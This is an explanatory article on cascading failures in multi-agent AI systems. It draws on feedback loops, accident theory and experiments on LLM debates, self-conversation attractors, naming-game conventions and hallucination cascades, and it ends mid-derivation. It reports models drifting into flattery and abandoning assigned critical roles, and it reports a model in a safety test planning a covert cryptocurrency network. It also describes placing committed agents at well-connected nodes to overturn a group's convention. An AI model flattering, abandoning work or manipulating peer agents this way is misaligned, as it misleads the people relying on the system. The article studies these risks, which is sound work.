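# How failures spread through connected AI agents when no human is checking

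## Agents, feedback loops and human checks

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do next and acts in pursuit of a goal. Most new agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and people use them to write software, answer customers, search the web and book travel. When the output of one agent becomes the input of another, the two form an agent-to-agent system. Such a system can work quickly, partly because it doesn't wait for a person to read what the agents send each other, but mistakes can also spread through it. An agent that receives a wrong figure will often build on it, the next agent will build on the result, and by the time someone notices a problem, the original error may be many steps back.

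Long before language models existed, engineers and sociologists studied failures of this sort in power grids, nuclear plants and air traffic. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI agents, and two very simple programs are enough to introduce most of it.

### What an agent is and how agents connect

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for its government, describes the inner cycle of a language-model agent in three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, which feeds the next plan. In the ordinary software around the model, a "harness" runs the cycle and turns the model's text into actions, and a "scaffold" gives the model access to files, websites and memory. The harness can also include a checkpoint where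 the agent must wait for a person's approval. By this test, an agent must keep observing and acting, so a model that answers a single question and stops doesn't qualify, but a program of a few lines can. We can therefore learn something about newer agents from the failures of simple automation.

How agents connect affects where an error can spread. In a chain, or pipeline, each agent does one stage of the work in a set order, such as drafting, then editing, then publishing. An early error passes through every later stage, but it returns to the start only if the last stage feeds the first. In a hub with workers, a coordinating agent splits a job among the workers and assembles their results, as commercial coding tools already do. If the hub misreads the job, all the workers will do the wrong work, even if they never communicate with each other. Where every agent can message every other, the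 number of links grows much faster than the number of agents (five agents have 10 possible links, fifty have 1,225), and an error can return to its origin by many routes.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, through something they share. For example, one agent edits a file or changes a price in a market, and another reads it an hour later. Possibly nobody planned this connection or knows it exists. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with industry representatives in mid-2026 that organisations still rarely linked agents on purpose, but that agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

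The format of the messages between agents matters as much as the connections themselves. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain English sentence that is accurate but leaves out the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a required field for each item would have halted the booking until someone supplied the missing details, though it would not have caught a wrong answer.

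### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Human involvement is usually described by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is *in* the loop when the system waits for approval of each action. Some banks, for example, hold an online card payment until the cardholder confirms it on a phone. A person is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Cruise control works this way, keeping the car's speed until the driver brakes. A person is *out* of the loop when the system runs and nobody approves or watches its actions, as when a thermostat turns on the boiler while the household sleeps.

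An employee who approves two hundred requests an hour without reading them is formally in the loop but isn't checking anything. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents are too fast and too numerous for their reviewers to scrutinise. A person may also check only one link in the chain. For example, a manager may read every finished report from a pipeline but never see the messages between agents that shaped it.

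### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon unintentionally ran an agent-to-agent system. Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a researcher in his biology laboratory went to the site to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

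The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained that Amazon let outside sellers set prices with programs that take rivals' prices into account. The two programs in this case used no language model, and each did one multiplication. Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule made sense by itself, and Eisen had a plausible guess at the motives. Profnath probably owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Bordeebook, which had the better feedback record, probably owned none and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

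Together they made a feedback loop, in which each price depends on an earlier value of itself. Start with profnath's price. Bordeebook's program multiplies it by 1.270589, profnath's program multiplies the result by 0.9983, and the outcome is profnath's next price. One full round therefore multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This number is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it goes round a feedback loop. A gain of 1.268 raises the price by about 27 per cent per round. Three rounds multiply it by 1.268³, or about 2.04, so the price doubles roughly every three days.

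The calculated peak price closely matches the recorded one. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes a CNN account that says Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April. That is enough time for ten daily rounds of price changes. With profnath at $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gives a price of about $2.198 million. Ten rounds multiply that by 10.78, to about $23.7 million. The actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

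Prices would have fallen if the gain had been below 1. Given bordeebook's markup, that would have required profnath to undercut its rival by more than about 21 per cent. At a multiplier of 0.75, for instance, the gain is 0.953, and a $100 book costs about $62 after ten rounds and keeps getting cheaper. The gain is the product of the two sellers' multipliers, but each owner knew only their own, and nobody had a reason to multiply the two. Eisen doubted that this was the only such spiral, since any two sellers whose multipliers had a product above 1 would create one, and he thought stranger things could happen with more sellers. If three sellers in a ring each add 10 per cent, the gain is already 1.33.

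Anyone who looked at the listing after two weeks of daily rounds would have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing why. If the climb began near $106.23, the price to which profnath returned on 19 April, profnath's copy would by then have cost about $3,000, while used copies were priced at $35. A person who had to approve each change might have been less likely to notice the problem, because each step was a rise of 27 per cent, which is steep but not absurd. Only a comparison with the used copies or with the previous month's price would have revealed the error.

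A machine could have done this check. Eisen remarked that the programs had no "sanity check". A rule that froze any price above $1,000 would have stopped profnath's price in the tenth round. Such a rule is a circuit breaker, which automatically pauses or limits a system when some measured quantity passes a set level. Circuit breakers matter more as loops get faster, because people have less time to notice a problem. At this gain, prices take about 51 rounds to climb from ordinary levels to the peak. That is seven weeks at one round a day, which gives a seller who looks in every Friday seven chances to notice, but less than a minute at one round a second.

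Someone eventually noticed, and profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, the same markup as before, so the climb would have started again if profnath had also kept its old pricing rule. This reset worked immediately, but some systems are harder to reset because they have entered a metastable failure, a bad state that keeps itself going after the event that caused it has passed.

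Suppose profnath's program instead took the average of its usual price and a fixed reference of $100. The gain would drop by half, to 0.634, and the price would settle near $137 from almost any starting point. After ten rounds, a starting price of $1,000 would reach about $146, and one of $20 about $135. An attractor is a pattern of behaviour to which a system returns from many different starting points. Attractors make a system look safe, and often it is. But the resting price depends on how heavily the program weighs its rival's price. If that weight rises from a half to three quarters, the price settles near $514. At four fifths, the gain passes 1, so there is no resting price and the spiral returns. Someone who had watched the price stay at $137 for a year would have had no warning that a change in the weight could restart the spiral.

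### Accidents that nobody designed

The fly book case harmed no one, but more serious losses tend to come from a cascade, in which a failure in one part of a system causes failures in others, so the total damage exceeds that of the first fault. The standard example is a power grid, where a failed line's load shifts to neighbouring lines, and some of those overload and fail too.

How far a failure spreads depends largely on what safety researchers call coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a tightly coupled system as one in which a change in one part can rapidly affect the others. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, stresses that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it starts. A loosely coupled organization, such as a university, has more slack. It can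 find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a dean's bad decision, and an hour's delay seldom matters.

The sociologist Charles Perrow combined tight coupling with a separate property, complex interaction, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Interactions are complex when parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Shared components, feedback loops and instruments that give only indirect information make such interactions more likely. An assembly line has few of them, because a fault in the middle does not interact in unexpected ways with a fault near the end.

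In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow argues that parts will fail because nothing people build is perfect. Designers add backups and alarms, but occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that no designer or training manual anticipated, and together they get past the safeguards. In a loosely coupled system, the operators have time to work out what is going on, but in a tightly coupled one, the failure spreads before they can. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, however rare they may be and however hard everyone tries to prevent them.

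Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, the fourth involved a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The instruments gave readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what the others had missed. This suggests that putting a person in the loop may not solve the problem, since trained people were there throughout and the help came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours with the same readings.

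Warnings and safeguards, the usual remedy, add complexity, and Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that they may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow therefore concludes that some systems with great potential for catastrophe should be abandoned, scaled back or rebuilt with simpler interactions and looser coupling. However, the theory explains fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow attributes Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to large, avoidable mistakes, and holds that ordinary failures of single components are far more common than true system accidents.

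The main reply came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that had noticed that certain hazardous organisations had remarkably few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, the most extreme and least stable of the activities the group had looked at. The crews were young and turned over constantly, yet they performed so well that Rochlin and colleagues thought existing theory could not account for it. From this and similar cases, the Berkeley group listed habits that keep dangerous work safe: leaders treat safety and performance as equal priorities, and the whole organisation agrees; people close to a problem can make decisions within a strong common culture; everyone studies near misses; and there is plenty of backup. If the group is right, good organisation can make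 up for a dangerous structure.

Dulac and colleagues criticise both the Berkeley studies and Perrow. They argue that the organisations in the Berkeley studies were not tightly coupled to begin with. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened its coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted hand-offs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the plane. These cases therefore support Perrow. But Dulac and colleagues also argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, when designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Designers don't have to foresee every accident to do this kind of work. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, even though nobody made a complete list of the ways a ship can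 sink.

This middle position seems the most useful of the three for agent-to-agent systems, and the fly book fits it. Neither pricing program failed. Dulac and colleagues point out that working components can interact unsafely, which Perrow's emphasis on failures tends to obscure. A price ceiling would have worked even if nobody had predicted the loop. Language-model agents make the problem harder in both of the ways Perrow describes. They exchange free text along routes that nobody may have mapped, and they run so fast that, as Reid and colleagues warn, a failure can spread through the system before a human can intervene. But the speed is partly a design choice, because designers can add pauses between agents, much as aircraft are kept a set distance apart.

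### A classification for AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies many of these ideas to AI. The report, for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, warns that agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. Of these, "network effects" and "destabilising dynamics" deal most directly with how problems spread and grow.

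Network effects come from the way agents are connected. For example, information can degrade as it passes from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues measured this in a small experiment with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. One language model, GPT-4, wrote ten factual questions about each article. Another, GPT-3.5, repeatedly rewrote every article in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, with no attacker involved. Both models are now old, and a humorous rewrite is likely to drop detail, so the figures are a poor guide to the rate to expect from current agents. The experiment does show that information can be lost over a series of rewrites in a way that checking any single one would not reveal.

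The connections between agents can also change, for example when a developer's update suddenly links or cuts off many agents. Another danger arises when many agents run on a few similar models, which safety researchers call a monoculture. These agents are likely to make the same mistake at the same time and cannot be counted on to catch each other's errors.

Hammond and colleagues list five destabilising dynamics that arise when agents keep adjusting to one another. The first three are feedback loops like the booksellers', endless cycles, and chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. The fourth is phase transitions, where a small change creates or destroys an attractor and the system abruptly behaves differently, as happened to the imaginary bookseller between a weight of three quarters and one of four fifths. The fifth is distributional shift, where agents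 meet conditions unlike those of their training, often because other agents have changed their behaviour.

The evidence for this part of the classification was thin in early 2025. Most studies of unstable dynamics had used small abstract games and simple learning programs, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in a leading AI system. A language model also has no fixed multiplier, so nobody can calculate its loop gain from two numbers, and the gain may differ between inputs. Hammond and colleagues could cite few examples with modern models. One was a 2023 demonstration that connected a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images in a loop with DALL-E 3, which generates them. Whether the output stayed stable or drifted depended on the starting input.

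## Language models that settle into a pattern when they talk to each other

The loop between GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 was a single demonstration. Researchers have since run controlled experiments in which language models talk to each other, and many of the conversations end in recognisable patterns that no developer intended. In pairs of models, the patterns mostly concern style and subject matter. Agents in larger groups form something closer to a shared rule, and sometimes very few of them can replace it with another.

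### Debates between two models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 contested topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and free college tuition. The instructions gave one debater reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. After a neutral opening remark, the two exchanged replies for 20 turns without a human. In some debates both sides were copies of the same model ("self-play"), and in others they were different models ("mixed play").

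To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each reply then becomes a point in a space, and the distance between two points shows how much the replies differ. Since any two replies about zoos will resemble each other, the researchers subtracted the average for each topic. In self-play, the models began close together and drifted apart, each towards its own region. The researchers measured how distinct these regions were with a basin separation score, which for a model A is

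S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here B is the other model whose final replies lie nearest to A's. The top of the fraction is the average squared distance between a final reply by A and a final reply by B. The bottom is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre. Scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping took any score above 1 as a sign that a model had a region of its own.

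This threshold is too easy to pass. The numerator always equals W(A) plus the average squared distance of B's replies from A's centre, so no model can score below 1. Two models whose final replies coincided exactly would both score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The silhouette score is a better guide. It compares how close each point is to its own group and to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.066. Ko and Geiping shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found that this was more than chance would produce, but such a low score means that the regions overlap heavily.

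The regions seem to come from the models rather than the set-up. They appeared again when the researchers gave both debaters the neutral role of "discussant", when they repeated some debates with three different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a model's replies), and when they measured the text with a different program. It is less clear whether "attractor" is the right word. An attractor should bring different starting points together, but replies on different topics became more alike by the last turn for only three models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5) and less alike for the other five.

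When two different models debated, each usually ended up between its own region and its partner's. The gap between them shrank by 23.6 per cent on average, but by 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and not at all for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some models moved further than others. On a scale where 0 means that a model ended where it would have against itself, and 1 means that it ended where its partner would have, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and Nemotron 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest figure, 0.67, but it debated only one other model. Claude Haiku shifted each of its five partners more than they shifted it, although the difference with Qwen was too small to be sure of.

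These movements correspond to recognisable habits. A separate model scored the replies for various traits, and Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. Its partners made more such comments than they did in self-play. GPT-4o mini and Qwen made their partners more flattering. Across all the debates, the average agreement score (from −1 to 1) rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few, while hedging (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.39 to 0.10. The models had been told to disagree but drifted towards confident agreement, so an agent assigned to be a critic may not keep criticising.

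Grok was an exception. In mixed debates, its replies came to resemble its partner's, but it held firmly to its original position. Two models can therefore come to write alike while still disagreeing.

### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

The best-known example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025. In its experiments, two copies of the model talked to each other with almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom." Between 90 and 100 per cent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. The models then thanked each other lavishly, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript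 on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the pattern comes from a slight bias towards warm, spiritual talk, which training may have given Claude and which is too weak to notice in a single answer. When two copies of Claude talk, each reply builds on the last, so the bias grows. Alexander compares this to repeatedly asking an image generator to reproduce its own last picture, which makes a barely visible bias grotesque after enough rounds.

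In the terms used for the booksellers, the loop gain is slightly above 1. If each reply made the spiritual content 10 per cent stronger, it would roughly double in 7 turns and grow more than seventeenfold in 30. Nobody has measured this rate for Claude, but the example shows why conversation length matters so much. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and gratitude but had not reached bliss.

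In the interview *Claude Finds God* (2025), Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discussed amplification as an explanation. Bowman thought it "feels about right", but Fish was surprised that one theme so consistently won out over the others a model might exaggerate. An interviewer objected that if each reply intensifies the last, the conversations should become more and more excited, but the longest ones calm down and fade into near silence. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases. Simple amplification therefore explains how a weak tendency can take over a conversation better than it explains where the conversation stops.

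The pattern also changes between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page that summarises later tests of this kind, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, "performativity" for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. The Haiku result fits the habit that Ko and Geiping found in debates, a very different setting, so at least some of a model's tendencies probably carry over from one setting to another. But someone who knows how one version behaves in long exchanges can't assume that the next version will behave the same way.

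### A naming game with 24 agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word for something, to test whether a pattern can spread through a whole group of language models rather than just a pair. Their paper, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025.

The game has 24 agents, all running on the same language model. The software repeatedly picks two at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent has a record of its last five meetings, including both choices, whether they matched, and the points. Its instructions are to maximise its own score, with no mention of a group, so it has no reason to aim for agreement across the group.

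At first the agents rarely match. After a match, an agent nearly always uses the same letter again, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's. A letter that is slightly more common than the others therefore spreads faster, which makes it still more likely to match next time. In three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

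Over many repetitions of the game, some letters won much more often than chance would predict, and the favourites differed between models. In some cases, this was because individual agents preferred those letters from the start. With the full alphabet available, for example, agents overwhelmingly picked A. But the bias also appeared when agents' first choices were evenly split between the letters.

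Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one such case, with Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, with nothing in memory, the model picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The second choice was also even, but by the third, the share of M had risen to 56.3 per cent. The difference came from how the model responded to certain histories. After failing twice, first by playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. An unbiased model would have chosen Q equally often when the letters were swapped, but this one did so only 45.1 per cent of the time. More agents therefore moved to M, later agents met M more often, and the group settled on it.

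The model already had the preference, but a test that asked a single agent with no history to choose a letter would have missed it. To find it, the tester would have had to supply the kinds of history that agents acquire by interacting with each other. This explanation seems more useful than saying that groups have biases their members lack, because it suggests what to test.

### Small groups and large ones

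The same research team then developed a way to study groups far too large to run on real language models. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, showed four models every possible memory of five meetings in a game with two words, and recorded how likely each model was to choose each word next. Simulated agents could then choose words using these probabilities, without running the model again. The results closely matched those from direct runs of the models.

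Across eleven word pairs, interaction sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there had been none. For instance, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The results also differed by model. Agents from all four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

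Group size mattered as much as the model. In small groups, luck in the first few meetings can decide the result, so repeated runs end differently, but this luck averages out as groups grow. As the number of GPT-4o agents increased, the share of runs in which "African" beat "White" rose from 63 to 72, then 98, then 100 per cent. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tested a system with 20 agents might therefore see varied results and conclude that no harmful pattern dominates, even though the same system with several thousand agents would settle into one every time.

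Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a very large group. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. It changes over time according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave state k, since every meeting updates their memory. The second counts agents that enter it. Here xᵢxⱼ is how often an agent in state i meets one in state j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the meeting leaves the first agent in state k. The group can come to rest when everyone remembers only the first word, or only the second. But it settles at one of these resting points only if small disturbances around that point die out, which is equivalent to a loop gain below 1. If both points are stable, the starting mixture determines which one the group reaches. A few Llama groups reached neither and stayed split however long the simulation ran.

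### How many agents can overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a word, nothing in the game gives its members a reason to change. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly an agreement holds by adding a committed minority of agents that always use the other word. The whole group switched when these agents exceeded a certain number; otherwise, the rest mostly kept to the old word.

In experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Among the language models it varied widely. One committed Llama 3 agent in a group of 48, or 2 per cent, was enough to overturn a weak convention, whereas overturning a strong one among Llama 2 agents took 67 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell within that range. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker word with no committed agents at all. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter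 memories and played in a larger group, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues give figures for four models under the same conditions. They simulated 10,000 agents, using the same response tables as Flint and colleagues, and placed the committed agents at random. The "stronger" word is the one the group would normally settle on by itself. The figures are medians over the word pairs and exclude cases where the convention collapsed on its own.

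| Model | Stronger word, every agent can meet every other | Weaker word, every agent can meet every other | Stronger word, four contacts each | Weaker word, four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

The last two columns matter because real agents rarely have equal access to all the others. For most of the models, limiting each agent to four contacts made a convention easier to overturn, in some cases by a factor of two or three. Llama instead needed a somewhat larger minority to give up the stronger word. The connections could change the outcome even without any committed agents. GPT-4o agents choosing between "tall" and "short" nearly always settled on "tall" when everyone could meet everyone, but on "short" when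 each had four contacts.

The committed agents' position in the network mattered even more. In a network where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median minority needed was 35 per cent if the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16 per cent if they were scattered at random, and 3 per cent if they were the best connected. Passaro and colleagues present this as an attack that requires no tampering with the other agents or their messages. But a well-connected agent that keeps giving the same answer because of an outdated setting or a bug would behave in the same way, so an attacker may not be necessary.

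Tipping is hard to foresee because a fragile convention can look the same as a sturdy one. Before the committed agents arrive, every pair is matching and every score is rising, whether it would take one dissenter or thousands to change the convention. A monitor that tracked only the success rate would give no warning. Someone would have to disturb the convention on purpose, preferably in a copy of the system, to find out how fragile it was.

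### Is any of this more than recall?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that the conventions had emerged spontaneously. They argued that the rules of the simulation make an agent favour the last word that matched, so further matches on that word are to be expected. They also argued that the models were probably trained on the scientific literature about such games and may simply be reproducing the behaviour it describes. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and repetition as the best move after a match, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

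In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported that every model they tested, when asked, wrongly described the game as having one opponent instead of a population. If each pair had kept its first successful word, as the models' answers recommended, different pairs would have kept different words and the group would never have agreed. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why a minority can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandon one unprompted.

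The critics are right that agreement alone shows little. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly notes that the scoring rewards matching, and researchers have known since the 1990s that such rewards produce conventions. It also argues that once a group is large enough that every run ends the same way, the result is not a true norm, because a real convention could have turned out otherwise, as driving on the left or the right could.

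The reply is convincing on the biases and the tipping points, however, since neither follows from having the game in the training data. For anyone running a group of agents, the origin of the behaviour matters less than its effects. Agents that copy one another because their training data described coordination games will still switch under pressure from a committed minority. A result that is certain in large groups can also do more harm than one that depends on luck.

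A more practical weakness is that much of the follow-up work comes from overlapping teams and reuses the same tables of responses from four models, all now old. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) is an exception. It used 16 separate instances of a language model instead of simulating agents from stored tables, and placed them in fixed networks where each had three neighbours and chose among ten letters. Passaro and colleagues, whose own simulations fixed memory at five meetings, cite this work as evidence that agreement depends on how much the agents remember. We can therefore infer little about a current system from the exact percentages in the table. The finding that the threshold varies widely with the model, the words and the connections is more reliable, and is a reason not to rely on the 25 per cent threshold known from people.

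### From words to actions

None of these experiments gave the agents a real job. A debater loses nothing by sliding into flattery, but an agent whose program fails to run gets an error message regardless of how much the agents praise each other. Such feedback anchors the loop to something outside it, as the fixed $100 reference anchored the bookseller's price. Alexander similarly expects small biases to accumulate only when nothing grounds the conversation. Bowman also reported that instructions could steer the Claude conversations elsewhere, although models left to chat about a topic tended to finish it, thank each other and drift into bliss.

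Giving a model a task does not always prevent the drift. Anthropic also saw the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role. In one test, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. The model began by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency transfers and dead drops, and ended up writing fragments of Zen verse. The drift arguably made this outcome safer because it stopped the planning, but it would also have made an agent abandon legitimate work. These tests were conversations, so we can't infer from them how often agents drift when their tools return real results.

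An odd style also doesn't show that agents are acting dangerously. Grok's debates show that style and position don't always change together, and actions are even less closely tied to style. Two coding agents might exchange hundreds of compliments and still produce a correct program. Agents that write soberly might share a bad habit, such as skipping a slow test, and finding it would require recording what they do as well as what they write.

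The naming game comes closer to practical work, because agents that share a job often have to match each other on arbitrary choices, such as whether 4/5 means April or May. No outside fact makes one answer better, so whatever spreads first can stick. If one agent then reads dates the other way, both agents will work as designed, but the orders will arrive a month late. Someone can in principle check a statement of fact against the world, but agents in a working pipeline may still agree on a false one if none of them checks.

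## One false statement in a working pipeline

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Adding more steps at the same accuracy lowers that probability further.

Unlike a bulb, an agent can notice and fix a mistake made earlier in the pipeline. If each step fixed an existing error 30 per cent of the time, the same pipeline would succeed in about 86 per cent of runs. But an agent can also repeat a mistake to several others, which repeat it in turn, until one agent's guess looks like common knowledge. Experiments have found both effects, and the outcome depends heavily on where the error starts.

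### Chains that correct their own errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring hallucinations, the fluent but unsupported statements that language models sometimes produce. They ran 500 short chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own version. They then split every answer into single factual claims and used reference facts and a language model's judgement to score how poorly supported each claim was, from 0 to 1.

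In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, 35 per cent were errors that the next agent corrected, 19 per cent were errors it toned down, 21 per cent were errors it left unchanged, and only 7 per cent were errors it made worse.

Part of this improvement probably comes from the order of the models. Llama 3 70B had the lowest score of the three models and seems always to have gone last, with GPT-5.3 first, since each model's average score exactly matches the average for its position. A separate test that varied the order gives a fairer estimate. GPT-5.3's score fell from about 0.42 when it went first to about 0.33 when it went last. Reading the other models' drafts therefore helped it, but only a little over half as much as the main result suggests.

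The factual accuracy of the final answers fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents removed or "corrected" some true statements along with the false ones. A single agent that could consult documents scored 0.815. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of up to seven agents and runs with planted errors, but their tables include no results for either.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

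In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when a false claim enters a group of agents and stays there. They say an agent *adopts* the claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. For example, if an early message names the wrong version of a software library, an agent that writes code for that version has adopted the claim even if it never mentions the version. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. A *false consensus* exists when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a set level for several rounds.

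The model has three inputs. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one message that contains it. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in a given round, either because it checks the claim or because it loses track of it. The connection matrix A records which agents read which others, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise.

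Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. If it has, it keeps the claim with probability 1 − δ. If it hasn't, it may pick up the claim from any agent it reads. Agent j passes the claim on with probability βsⱼ(t), and so fails to with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). Assuming these attempts are independent, we get the chance that all of them fail by multiplying the separate chances of failure, and at least one succeeds the rest of the time. Together, this gives the update rule:

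sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

Early on, when few agents have adopted the claim, the rule becomes much simpler. Two sources will rarely succeed at the same moment, so the expression in square brackets is close to the sum of the separate chances, β Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ(t). Nearly every agent is still free of the claim, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. For all the agents at once, this leaves

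s(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s(t) + β A s(t)

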